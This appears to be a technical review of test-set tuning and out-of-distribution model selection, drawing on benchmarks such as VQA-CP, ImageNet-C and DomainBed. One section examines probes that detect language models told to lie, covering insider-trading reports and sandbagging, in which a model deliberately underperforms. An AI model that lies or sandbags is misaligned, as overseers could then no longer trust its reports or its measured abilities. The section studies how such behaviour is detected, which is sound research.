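Where there was no gain, the two selection rules had nearly always picked the same model. The average gain was statistically significant for all 40 combinations of architecture and benchmark, but it was small. On CIFAR-10 and MNIST-1D it was about half as large as the ordinary variation between runs, and on the language tasks it was typically 0.7 to 1.0 times as large. Both rules ranked the eight architectures in the same order on three benchmarks. On each of the other two, one adjacent pair swapped places, and the two architectures in that pair were too close to tell apart.

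Fregonara and colleagues conclude that researchers can tune on the test set as long as they say so. They accept that it is unfair to compare a model tuned on test data with one tuned on validation data, but argue that a leaderboard is still valid if everyone tunes the same way. Some researchers already tune on test data. For example, the developers of BERT, an influential language model, tried several random restarts and kept the one that performed best on a development set that the field commonly uses in place of a test set.

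The paper acknowledges the experiment's limits. Its searches were random, so no choice depended on an earlier score, and each run represents one search by one team rather than years of tuning by a whole field. Each search also tried only 30 settings. When the researchers repeated one case with 100 settings and much larger validation and test sets, the two rules still agreed in 16 of 30 runs, compared with 17 before.

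Other work on hyperparameter search has found rarer but more serious failures. Schneider and colleagues define overtuning as ending a search with a setting that performs worse on new data than one that ranked best earlier in the search. They reanalysed seven large collections of search results, leaving out runs in which tuning had achieved almost nothing. About 60% of the remaining runs showed no overtuning. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the first one tried. Overtuning was less common with more data and with repeated cross-validation, which averages results over many splits.

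A less random search can inflate the validation score more and still find a better model. In the same data, Schneider and colleagues found that Bayesian optimisation, which uses earlier scores to decide which settings to try next, made overtuning slightly more likely than random search did, but smaller when it occurred. They also cite a 2025 study by Schröder and colleagues in which Bayesian optimisation produced a wider gap between validation and test scores, but its final models did slightly better on the test data.

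### Why random splits leave the question open

These studies are good evidence that selection on ID test data usually does limited damage. But they measure only selection optimism, the smaller of the two components that disappear in a new regime. In the Delft experiment, the validation and test sets were random halves of the same data. A candidate with an advantage on one half had the same advantage on the other, apart from sampling noise, so the comparison could not detect a regime-specific gain. In the worked example, selection optimism was 0.6 points, well within the range of the Delft results, while the regime-specific gain was almost ten times as large.

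In one part of the Delft study, Fregonara and colleagues tested their chosen CIFAR-10 models under a slight shift, using the 2,000 images that Recht and colleagues had collected. Models selected on the original validation data averaged 86.16% accuracy on these images and those selected on the original test data averaged 86.12%, so selecting on the original test data no longer gave an advantage. Selecting directly on the new images gave 86.55%. This gain of about 0.4 points is over three times the average gain on the original test data, but it need not be specific to the new regime. The new test set is smaller and accuracy on it is lower, which together make the sampling noise more than three times as large.

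For larger shifts, the most direct evidence is the comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz described earlier. Selecting on the test domain raised accuracy by two or three points, even on images that were not used for selection.

### When rankings agree

Most of the other evidence compares models' accuracy on ID data with their accuracy on one OOD dataset. If the two accuracies rise closely together, the regime-specific part must be small.

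In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) made such comparisons with more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's ID accuracy against its OOD accuracy on the probit scale and fitted a straight line. R² is the share of the variation in OOD accuracy that the line explains.

| Shift | R² |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to the new test set built by Recht and colleagues | 0.995 |
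| ImageNet to its new test set | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 to the same pictures with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images to later years, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras in new places, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras to cameras in new places, models without pretraining | 0.536 |

For CIFAR-10 and one of its replications, changing the hyperparameters, the length of training or the amount of data moved a model along the line rather than off it. Developers usually make these choices, so this is encouraging for model selection. If accuracy in each of two unfamiliar regimes had an R² of 0.99 with ID accuracy, the correlation between the two regimes would be at least 0.98. Nearly all of the best model's lead in one regime would then carry over to the other.

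Where that is true, though, developers have little reason to select on the test regime. They can follow the rule, select on ordinary validation data, and get almost the same model. When selecting on the test regime does give a substantially different model, part of its gain may not carry over.

An R² from thousands of varied models can also overstate how well rankings agree within a shortlist. Suppose OOD accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points across all models and a line explains 95% of the variance. The unexplained part then has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If a team is choosing among twenty good settings whose predicted accuracies have a standard deviation of only about 2 points, the line would explain less than half of the variance among them.

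### When rankings conflict

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions, most clearly on Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the level of random guessing, to 95% at the new hospital. Averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the variation. The relation was also weak for some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10, such as random pixel noise.

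On some datasets, OOD accuracy even falls as ID accuracy rises. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) started from ten Camelyon17 networks that differed only in their training seed. They retrained the last layer of each network with ten new seeds for one to ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 models. Within nearly every group that shared a starting network, OOD accuracy, measured at a new hospital, fell as ID accuracy rose. These models covered a narrow range of ID accuracies, so the team also trained sets of classifiers with a penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. These classifiers covered a wider range and showed the pattern much more clearly. Their OOD accuracy at first rose with ID accuracy, then fell.

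Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five further datasets. One was Waterbirds, in which models classify birds shown against land or water. There, ID and OOD accuracy often peaked at different stages of training. Teney and colleagues attribute the conflict to features that predict the label in one regime and mislead in another. If most waterbirds in the training data appear over water, a model that relies more on the background will do better on ID data and worse where the backgrounds differ. They also prove, for a simple linear model, that adding one such feature can reduce ID error while increasing OOD error.

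Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed these patterns because of the models they compared. When they plotted only their own Camelyon17 models with ten passes of training, and put all ten starting networks on one chart, the inverse pattern disappeared. The models instead formed a vertical band, with similar ID accuracy and very different OOD accuracy, as an earlier study had reported. This convincingly explains how researchers could overlook a conflict, but it doesn't show how often conflicts occur, which Teney and colleagues say is hard to estimate. They suggest that conflicts become more likely as the shift grows. *Accuracy on the Wrong Line* (2024) finds, in theory and in experiments, that wrong labels in the training data, combined with irrelevant features, can also make the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy negative.

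Even when accuracy on ID data and accuracy on one test regime are inversely correlated, gains on that regime may carry over to others. The Camelyon17 model that does best at the new hospital might ignore local staining methods and so do well at many hospitals, or it might happen to suit that hospital's stains. Developers could find out which by testing it at a third hospital.

Tuning on test data can change how methods rank, even when every method is tuned the same way. Suppose researchers compare two training methods with twenty settings each, with the same shared spread of 3 points and the same noise as in the worked example. Method 1 averages 81% and has a regime-specific spread of 1 point. Method 2 averages 80% and has a regime-specific spread of 4 points. If the researchers select settings for both on the test regime, they will report on average 87.4% for Method 1 and 89.6% for Method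 2. In a new regime with the same means, the chosen models would average 85.9% and 83.3%. The reported ranking is wrong because selecting on the test regime raises the score more for the method whose results vary more there.

Developers may be able to tell without labels whether ID and OOD accuracy are strongly related. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) measured how often pairs of neural networks gave the same answer, which requires only the inputs. When ID and OOD accuracy had a strong linear relation, so did ID and OOD agreement, with almost the same slope. When the relation between accuracies was weak, the relation between agreements was similarly weak. A team that wants to claim generalisation should run this check on a validation regime, because even unlabelled inputs from the test regime could influence its choice of selection method.

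## Designing features with the test shift in view

Developers can fit every parameter to the training data and still build knowledge of the test into a model through decisions they make before training, such as which inputs the model receives, how to transform them and which extra examples to generate. Papers often leave these decisions out, so readers can't tell what a team knew when it made them.

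### A benchmark with reversed answers

In visual question answering, a model receives an image and a question about it, such as "Is there a dog in the picture?", and picks an answer from a list of more than a thousand. It can often guess correctly without using the image, because the right answer to most such questions in the usual datasets is yes.

VQA-CP (CP stands for "changing priors") is a benchmark meant to penalise such guessing. Its designers sorted the questions in an existing dataset, VQA v2, into 65 types by their first few words. They grouped the questions of each type by answer and assigned each group at random to the training or test data. Suppose the "yes" group for questions that begin "Is there a" goes to the training data and the "no" group goes to the test data. A model that learns to answer yes to these questions will get most of them wrong in the test. The separation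 is not perfect, but an answer that is common for a question type in training is usually rare for it in the test, and vice versa. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, the 2020 paper quoted earlier on adaptive overfitting, describes the two distributions as approximately inverse.

According to *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, almost all the methods published for VQA-CP exploited how the dataset was built. Many trained a second model to answer from the question alone, then pushed the main model away from the second model's guesses. Some used the opening words of the question directly, and one used the question-type labels that the designers had used to split the data. The paper also criticizes earlier methods by some of its own authors.

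Two other methods may have benefited by accident. They used records of where people look in an image when answering a question. The records covered only some of the training questions, and the answers to those questions were distributed more like the test answers. Nobody seems to have measured how much this helped.

### What guessing can score

To measure the effect of the reversal alone on accuracy, the researchers tested some deliberately useless methods. The table gives accuracy in percent. The ID column covers 8,000 questions held out from the training data, and "other" means questions whose answer is not yes, no or a number.

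| Method | ID, all | Test, all | Test, yes/no | Test, number | Test, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| Random answers, training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random answers, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
| Standard model, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| Standard model with regulariser | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |
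| Best published result in each column | rarely reported | 52.01 | 72.78 | 31.12 | 47.24 |

The inverted guesser ignores the image and uses only the first few words of the question. It counts how often each answer goes with each question type in training, then picks answers with probability inversely proportional to that count. If a question type had 90% yes and 10% no in training, it answers no nine times out of ten. On test questions with the opposite mix, it would be right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Its actual score on yes/no questions was 83.25%, more than ten points above the best published method.

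Masking prevents a trained model from giving its top-ranked answer. Masking nearly doubled the model's accuracy on yes/no questions in the test but halved its overall accuracy on in-distribution data.

The regulariser, an extra penalty during training, is closer to the published methods. The researchers paired each training question with a random image as well as its own, and trained the model to give the correct answer a low score when the image was random. They tried several weights for this penalty and kept the one with the best overall test score. The model reached 55.37%, higher than any published method, but its accuracy on ID data fell by more than ten points.

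On yes/no questions, the regularised model scored 83.89% on the out-of-distribution test set but only 64.22% on in-distribution data. A model that had stopped guessing from the wording should do about equally well on both. This one had probably learned to guess the answer that was less common in training. On the "other" questions, which have too many possible answers for guessing to work, it scored only a quarter of a point higher than the standard model.

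Most teams checked that a method still worked on familiar data by retraining it on VQA v2 and testing it there, but this did not reveal the problem. VQA v2 pairs each question with two images that call for different answers, so it has much less imbalance to invert. The same regulariser lowered accuracy by 2.7 points on VQA v2, compared with 10.5 points on the questions held out from VQA-CP's own training data.

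The researchers recommend testing one trained model on both ID and OOD data, and judging methods by the "other" questions alone. On those questions, three published methods beat their own baselines by 1.4 to 4.7 points, and two of the three also improved on ID data. These gains are smaller than the headline gains but more believable. For new benchmarks, they recommend several splits with different kinds of shift, because a method that relies on reversed answers would do badly on a split that changed something else.

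### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation adds altered copies of training examples, such as blurred or rotated pictures. It is still a dominant way to make image models robust to corrupted pictures, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026).

The altered copies can include the test shift itself. Rotated MNIST consists of handwritten digits turned to several angles, with one angle reserved for the test. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not allow developers to rotate the training digits. If random rotations cover the full range, the training data includes the reserved angle, and the test no longer contains an unfamiliar angle.

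Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's results on this benchmark show where random rotation would help. They used six angles from 0° to 75°. Ordinary training reached about 99% accuracy when the held-out angle was one of the middle four, which have training angles on both sides, but 95.6% at 0° and 96.7% at 75°. Only these two end angles require a model to go beyond the range it trained on, and random rotation would remove that difficulty.

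Developers can also arrive at rotation without using the test angle. *Selecting Data Augmentation for Simulating Interventions* (2020) proposes a procedure that uses only the training domains. For each candidate augmentation, it trains a classifier to tell the augmented training domains apart, then keeps the augmentation for which the classifier does worst. On digits at 0°, 30°, 60° and 90°, it picked rotation whichever angle was held out. The choice therefore passes the test given earlier, that a team would have made the same choice with a different regime held out. But someone had to include rotation among the candidates, and a good score shows only that the model can handle new angles.

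An augmentation can also resemble the test shift without matching it exactly. ImageNet-C is a widely used set of ImageNet pictures with 15 artificial corruptions, including noise, blur and fog. Researchers normally leave those exact corruptions out of their augmentations, but Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) found in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that this precaution is not enough. In a small experiment, they trained models on several kinds of altered picture, none of them with motion blur. Models trained on overlaid, slightly shifted copies did much better on motion-blurred pictures than a model trained on clean ones, because the overlaid copies look blurred. Training on pictures with altered colours did not help.

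To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues ran pictures through a network before and after an alteration and averaged the change in its last hidden layer. Call this average f. The distance between an augmentation scheme and a corruption is

d = min ‖f(a) − f̄(c)‖

where f̄(c) is the average of f over random versions of the corruption, and the minimum is over 100,000 alterations a sampled from the scheme. They used the nearest alteration rather than the average one because a model needs very few similar examples. When they mixed two corruptions in the training data, error on one of them stayed low until it had almost disappeared from the mixture. They then compared 512 schemes, made from every combination of nine basic alterations, on a version of the benchmark with smaller pictures. For 12 of the 15 corruptions, distance and error had a rank correlation above 0.6, so schemes closer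 to a corruption generally did better on it.

Next they created 30 new corruptions and kept the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They adjusted these ten so that a model with standard training made about as many errors on them as on ImageNet-C. They chose the selection procedure before looking at how the augmentation methods performed. The table shows error rates for some of those methods and how much each improved on standard training.

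| Training method | Error on ImageNet-C | Error on new corruptions | Improvement on ImageNet-C | Improvement on new corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 58.1% | 57.7% | | |
| AutoAugment | 55.0% | 55.7% | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| AugMix | 49.2% | 52.4% | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3% | 56.6% | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0% | 48.3% | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

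AugMix, which combines many simple alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, were nearly tied on ImageNet-C. On the new corruptions, AugMix kept about 60% of its improvement and Patch Gaussian about an eighth. Much of Patch Gaussian's improvement was specific to ImageNet-C, which contains several kinds of noise.

The new corruptions do not seem to be harder in general, since five other models that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on them. However, Mintun and colleagues chose corruptions for being unlike the old ones, so the losses are probably larger than on a typical unfamiliar corruption. The results also depend on which ten corruptions they kept. Without two of them, one of which resembles a kind of noise in ImageNet-C, AutoAugment and Patch Gaussian were hardly better than standard training (57.3% and 57.2% error, against 57.4%).

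Mintun and colleagues conclude that researchers should split the corruptions into validation and test sets, with dissimilar corruptions in each. The extra corruptions that ImageNet-C provides for validation are too similar to the test corruptions for this. Adding more images would not help, because a benchmark with 15 corruptions would still have only 15 examples of corruption.

### When prior knowledge is legitimate

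Engineers who know that customers will paste long documents into a chatbot should design their probe for harmful requests to handle long inputs. They could pad the short training prompts with irrelevant text, or run the probe on short passages of each document and report the highest score. Ignoring a known weakness just to keep the test from influencing the design would be irresponsible.

If the engineers design features for long documents from general knowledge and never use the reserved documents, a good score on those documents is sound evidence that the detector can handle long documents. It is weaker evidence that the detector can handle shifts nobody foresaw. To support that claim, the team needs to test on a shift it did not design for, such as disguised requests.

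It also matters whether the knowledge is about the conditions of use or about how someone built the test. Anyone who builds a question-answering system can reasonably expect answer frequencies to change, but only someone who knows how the benchmark's designers split the data would expect them to reverse.

One way to tell the difference is to ask how the design would perform under a different shift. A model that relies less on answer frequencies should do reasonably well whether "yes" becomes more or less common. The inverted guesser succeeds only if the frequencies reverse, and it got just 55% of yes/no questions right on ID data.

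A varied set of augmentations is also safer than a narrow one. Mintun and colleagues observe that more varied augmentation schemes tended to perform better on their new corruptions. They suggest that a scheme with many different alterations is more likely to include one similar to an unseen corruption. Some of their other results support this, since adding dissimilar alterations to a scheme did little harm as long as it also contained a similar one.

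### Preprocessing and feature selection

Before training, developers decide how to fill in missing values, whether to rescale or transform a column, and which columns to keep. Sauer, Boulesteix and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond algorithm hyperparameters*, call these choices preprocessing hyperparameters. They argue that many users of machine learning try out different options by hand without realising that this is tuning, and so neither report it nor allow for it when evaluating the model.

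Filling gaps with a mean computed from all the rows leaks information about the test hospital into the features. Taking the logarithm of a column estimates nothing from the data, but the decision to use it also carries information about that hospital if a developer tries the model with and without the logarithm and keeps whichever version does better there.

Trying different feature designs adds to the number of candidates. Suppose the engineers test twenty settings of their probe on long documents, with five ways of cleaning the text for each. They have compared a hundred candidates, though they may record only the twenty settings. Choosing the best of a hundred inflates the winner's score more than choosing the best of twenty.

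Selecting features can do much more damage, especially in gene-expression research, where a study may have thousands of measurements but few patients. Suppose researchers have 100 patients, half of them ill, and 5,000 measurements per patient that are pure noise. They keep the 20 measurements that differ most between the ill and healthy patients, and only then set aside 20 patients as a test set.

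If each measurement has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two group averages has a standard deviation of 0.2. The 20 largest differences out of 5,000 will average about 0.63, ignoring their signs. If the researchers reverse the sign of any measurement that is lower in the ill group and add up all 20, the groups' average totals will differ by about 12.7 (20 × 0.63), with a standard deviation of about 4.5 within each group (√20). A cut-off halfway between those averages will then classify about 92% of the test patients correctly, but it would be right for only half of new patients.

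The researchers could train the classifier on the other 80 patients alone and still get this result, because they had already used the test patients' data to choose the measurements. Cross-validation, which repeats the split so that every patient is in the test set once, would help only if the researchers chose the measurements again within each split, using just the training patients.

Using OOD test data to choose features can look like good practice. An analyst who wants a pneumonia detector to work everywhere may keep only the features that predict pneumonia equally well at every hospital. If those hospitals include the test hospital, the features have been chosen partly because they work there, and the test will overestimate how well they work at a new hospital.

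### Choosing layers and styles for deception probes

A probe's features are a language model's activations, and designers have to choose which of the model's layers to take them from. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained on early layers to recognise true statements mainly detected whether a sentence was affirmative or negated, which is of limited use on other tasks.

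In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) trained probes to detect when a model had been told to lie. The training data were answers to factual questions, half given under instructions to be honest and half under instructions to lie. On new answers of the same kind, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998 for four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. Kumar then told the models to answer in one of eight styles, such as a pirate's or a small child's. For the largest model (27 billion parameters), the average AUROC fell to 0.485, about chance.

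Kumar next trained probes on the original data plus four styles (pirate, formal, robotic and poetic), and tested them on the other four (Shakespearean, childlike, slang and sarcastic). The table gives the average AUROC on the four test styles for the two models used in this experiment.

| Probe | 4 billion parameters | 27 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Original training data, first experiment | 0.778 | 0.485 |
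| Original training data, second experiment | 0.916 | 0.921 |
| Original data plus four styles | 0.979 | 0.983 |

The probes weren't trained on the four test styles, but their designer already had scores for all eight styles from the first experiment. The paper gives no reason for dividing the styles as it does, though the division doesn't seem to have favoured the result. In the second experiment, probes trained on the original data did about equally well on both groups, so the test styles were not noticeably easier.

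The choice of layer raises a bigger doubt. For the 27-billion-parameter model, Kumar used layer 27 in the first experiment and layer 34 in the second. Kumar attributes the difference between the first two rows to this change. Styled training data added only 0.062 of the recovery from 0.485 to 0.983, and the rest came before the probe had any such data. The smaller model's score also rose between the experiments, and the paper does not explain why, so something besides the layer may have changed.

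Kumar concludes that the larger model's probe collapsed entirely because of narrow training data. The second row contradicts this, because a probe trained on the same narrow data did slightly better on the larger model than on the smaller one.

The original data could hardly have guided the choice of layer, because every layer beyond the first 30% had an AUROC above 0.996 on them. Kumar reports that the new layer was chosen in a fresh selection during the training with styles, but does not report which data were used. The scores on the test styles are a fair measure of how well the probe handles new styles only if the layer was chosen using the four training styles alone. If the test styles were also used, the scores are too high by an unknown amount. Kumar fixed predictions about how models represent deception before collecting data, but those predictions do not cover this experiment.

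Even at face value, the result covers only changes in style, because all eight styles used the same two instructions, to answer honestly or to give a false answer, with a sentence about style added. The probe may be detecting the instruction rather than the lie. It scored just as well when the model had been told to lie but gave the correct answer, and Kumar accepts that this makes the instruction the more likely explanation.

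### Choosing directions with the test labels

In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) state explicitly where their design uses test labels. They trained probes on one kind of deception, in which a model plays a role and has an opportunity to lie, and tested them on others. In one test, a model acting as a trader decides whether to report that it used inside information. In another, called sandbagging, a model deliberately does badly on some tasks.

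Yoo and Skapars first reduced the activations to 100 principal components, the directions along which the training activations vary most. To find the components that transfer best, they started from none and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples of the test deception, stopping when no addition raised it by more than 0.001. They fitted the probe's weights to the role-playing data throughout and used the test labels only to choose which components the probe could use.

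| Probe | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Role-playing data, all activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Role-playing data, components picked by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Role-playing data, components picked with test labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained directly on the test deception | 0.936 | 0.869 |

Yoo and Skapars picked components using test labels and got a probe almost as good as one trained directly on the test deception. They searched on four fifths of the test examples and measured on the remaining fifth, so luck with individual examples can't explain the improvement. They are still right to call the result an upper bound rather than an unbiased OOD estimate, because the components could suit one particular kind of deception.

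The chosen components suggest that the two kinds of deception call for different features. The search picked 13 components for the insider trading report and 15 for sandbagging, with three in common. Two random choices of those sizes from 100 components would share about two. This is only suggestive, since several components may carry similar information and the search may pick different ones each time. A more direct check would measure how well the components chosen for one kind of deception work on the other.

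The second row of the table comes from a method that needs no test labels. The language model GPT-5-mini read the role-playing examples at both extremes of each component, described what distinguished them, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component would be for detecting deception elsewhere. Yoo and Skapars kept the 19 components rated 6, the highest rating given, in both of two runs. This closed 78% of the gap to the label-based search on the insider trading report and 25% on sandbagging.

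GPT-5-mini never saw the test examples, so its ratings could not depend on them. But the people who wrote its instructions had scores on those tests for several other ways of picking components. The paper doesn't say whether they revised the instructions after seeing how the resulting probe performed. If they did, some of the improvement may be specific to these tests.

Yoo and Skapars also had to choose a layer, and took layer 15 from earlier work. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) had picked it because probes on that layer transferred best between datasets. For their larger main model, they tuned the layer and probe type on five kinds of true and false statement, such as statements about the world and about fictional characters. If they used the same statements for the smaller model that Yoo and Skapars adopted, the choice of layer did not depend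 on data about insider trading or sandbagging. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues do not restate which datasets they used for the smaller model, and they evaluate probes on both kinds of deception elsewhere in the paper.

Ying and colleagues report that probes trained on any one of the five kinds of statement work well on the other four. They chose the design for this property, so those scores are validation scores and are probably somewhat too high. On lies told to please a user, which played no part in the tuning they describe, probes trained on the other kinds had AUROCs of around 0.55.

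## Choosing models and hyperparameters without the test regime

After settling on features, developers still need a score for choosing a learning rate, a training length and one model out of many. Ordinary validation data may not be enough. Kumar, for instance, could hardly have used them to choose a layer for the deception probes. Developers can use several substitutes for the test regime, but each assumes something about how the test data relate to the data they already have.

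### Three selection methods

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz ran their comparison of training methods with DomainBed, software they wrote to test every method under the same conditions. Earlier papers had often left out how their authors chose hyperparameters, so readers couldn't rule out that they had used the test data. DomainBed hides one domain of a dataset, trains on the others, and chooses among the resulting models in three ways:

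- Training-domain validation sets aside part of each training domain, pools these parts, and picks the model with the highest accuracy on them. It assumes that the training and test data have similar distributions.
- Leave-one-domain-out cross-validation trains several models with the same hyperparameters, each without one of the training domains, and tests each model on the domain it missed. It picks the hyperparameters with the best average and retrains on all the training domains. It assumes that the training and test domains are random draws from one large population of domains.
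- Oracle selection picks the model with the highest accuracy on a sample of the test domain. It assumes that developers have labelled data from that domain.

DomainBed tries 20 random hyperparameter configurations for each method and hidden domain, and oracle selection gets one query per configuration, at the end of training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that without such limits, an "oracle" could train on the test domain. They repeated the whole study three times with new random choices, which makes it less likely that one lucky search explains a result.

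"In Search of Lost Domain Generalization" argues that choosing hyperparameters is a learning problem at least as hard as fitting the model, and that a domain generalisation method is therefore incomplete until its inventors say how to choose its hyperparameters.

### Coloured digits

The three selection methods differ most on Coloured MNIST, where the task is to sort handwritten digits, coloured red or green, into two classes by shape. The designers switched a quarter of the labels at random, so a model that uses only shape can be right at most 75% of the time. Colour is a better guide in two of the three domains, where it matches the label in 90% and 80% of the images. In the third it matches in only 10%, so a model that learned to use colour in the other two is wrong 90% of the time.

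Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), a training method designed for such cases, looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain. Shape meets this condition and colour does not. The table compares the accuracy of IRM with that of ordinary training, which just minimises errors on the pooled training data. The figures are percentages averaged over the hidden domains, and come from DomainBed's first release, which had nine methods. Later releases added others.

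| Dataset | Ordinary, training-domain | Ordinary, leave-one-out | Ordinary, oracle | IRM, training-domain | IRM, leave-one-out | IRM, oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | 52.0 | 34.2 | 58.5 | 51.8 | 36.3 | 70.2 |
| Rotated digits | 98.0 | 98.0 | 98.1 | 97.9 | 97.7 | 97.9 |
| Photographs from four collections | 77.4 | 76.8 | 77.8 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 77.1 |
| Photographs, art, cartoons, sketches | 85.7 | 83.3 | 87.1 | 84.4 | 82.9 | 84.6 |
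| Household objects | 67.5 | 67.3 | 67.1 | 66.6 | 66.7 | 67.2 |
| Wildlife cameras | 47.2 | 46.2 | 52.7 | 47.9 | 44.0 | 50.9 |
| Objects in six styles | 41.2 | 40.8 | 41.6 | 35.7 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Average | 67.0 | 63.8 | 68.9 | 66.0 | 62.9 | 69.2 |

With training-domain validation, IRM has no advantage on the coloured digits. When DomainBed holds out the domain with reversed colours, colour matches the label in about 85% of the training images. A model that relies on colour therefore scores about 85% on the validation data, while one that relies on shape scores at most 75%. Any of IRM's twenty configurations that lead the model to ignore colour will score about ten points lower and lose to a configuration in which IRM had little effect.

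When DomainBed holds out either of the other two domains, the training data includes the reversed images, so colour is almost useless overall and both methods learn shape. Scores of 75%, 75% and 10% would average 53%, close to what both methods got.

Oracle selection changes which configuration is chosen. On the reversed images, a model that classifies by colour scores 10% and one that classifies by shape scores up to 75%, so the configurations in which IRM worked now rank first. Ordinary training gains less from oracle selection, probably because few of its configurations ignore colour.

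IRM can therefore produce a model that ignores colour, but developers can recognise that model only if they already know that colour will be misleading. Developers who faced an unknown domain would have picked a different model, so 70.2% is the wrong figure for a generalisation claim. The chosen model may still be good, and it should also do well on digits with random colours or none.

### Why the average gain is small

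Oracle selection raised the average over all seven datasets by 1.9 points for ordinary training and 3.2 for IRM. The coloured digits account for 2.6 of IRM's 3.2 points. Without them, the gain is about 0.5 points for IRM and 1.2 for ordinary training, and most of that 1.2 comes from the wildlife cameras.

On the remaining datasets the selection method made little difference, presumably because configurations that did well on the training domains also did fairly well on the hidden one, or because all configurations performed about equally. The average gain of about two points is therefore a poor estimate of the gain on any particular dataset. The gain was 18.4 points for IRM on coloured digits and slightly negative for ordinary training on household objects.

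The average can also mislead readers about which method is better, because one artificial dataset combined with selection on test data can reverse the ranking. Under oracle selection, IRM leads by 0.3 points on average across all seven datasets but trails by 1.8 without the coloured digits.

Gagnon-Audet, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) found a similar contrast between artificial and real data in *WOODS*, a collection of ten time-series benchmarks. They built three artificial datasets with the same design as the coloured digits. In one, each signal combines a low and a high frequency. The high frequency matches the label 75% of the time in both training and test data, while the low frequency matches it 80% or 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. The other two datasets are short videos of coloured digits.

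When Gagnon-Audet and colleagues selected models by training-domain validation, all nine training methods scored about 10% on all three datasets. When they selected on the test domain instead, ordinary training averaged 23.7%, IRM 54.1% and VREx, which penalises differences in error between training domains, 54.7%. They conclude that IRM and VREx significantly outperform ordinary training under test-domain selection.

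However, guessing would score 50%, and the chosen IRM and VREx models scored between 49.7% and 52.7% on the two video datasets, so they may have learned almost nothing. Only their scores on the frequency dataset (58.8% and 63.7%) give much evidence that they used the reliable feature. When a shortcut reverses, oracle selection can favour a model that learned almost nothing over one that learned the shortcut.

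On five real datasets, including sleep recordings and sign-language videos, choosing hyperparameters by test accuracy raised each method's average by 0.6 to 2.6 points. IRM and VREx did worse than ordinary training both with and without access to the test domain.

### Rebalancing the validation data

These artificial datasets support an objection to the rule, that developers can't choose well without OOD data. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) raise it against DomainBed in *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization*. Validation data from the training domains contain the same misleading correlations as the training data, so they favour models that rely on those correlations. Li and colleagues think this is why many methods do worse under DomainBed's procedure than in the papers that introduced them.

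They alter the validation data rather than recommend that developers use the test domain. They first train a network to predict an image's training domain from the image and its label. The network therefore has to learn what else differs between the domains, such as how colour correlates with the label. They then pair each validation image with one that has a different label but nearly the same representation in this network. In a set of cows and camels, for example, a cow on grass would be paired with a camel on grass. Background no longer predicts the label in the paired set, so a model that relies on background does badly.

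Li and colleagues rebalanced their training data in the same way and reached 71.2% on the coloured digits, slightly more than IRM with oracle selection. They reached 69.7% with the reversed domain hidden. This is good evidence that developers can sometimes find a robust model without test data, but the training had changed too, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better selection.

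The approach assumes that the misleading correlation varies between the training domains. If every training hospital used portable scanners for its sickest patients to the same extent, scanner type wouldn't help the network distinguish the hospitals, and a model that relied on scanner type could still score well on the paired set.

### A separate validation regime

Developers can also choose models with a validation regime. In *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) compared this approach with training-domain validation, using the records of 30,680 intensive-care patients in the United States. Their models predicted death in hospital from the first 48 hours of a patient's stay. They trained on hospitals in the Midwest, West and Northeast, validated on hospitals with no recorded region, and tested on the South.

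To create a strong shift, they added a false clue to each record. The clue was a copy of the true outcome, reversed with a probability that depended on the region. It matched the outcome in 50% of the validation records and 10% of the test records, and they varied the match rate in training. The table gives the AUROC on the test region.

| Clue right in training | Ordinary, training-domain selection | Ordinary, validation regime | IRM, training-domain selection | IRM, validation regime |
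|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.305 | 0.678 | 0.347 | 0.733 |
| 70% | 0.694 | 0.697 | 0.704 | 0.748 |
| 50% | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.862 | 0.868 |
| No clue added | 0.879 | 0.871 | 0.870 | 0.851 |

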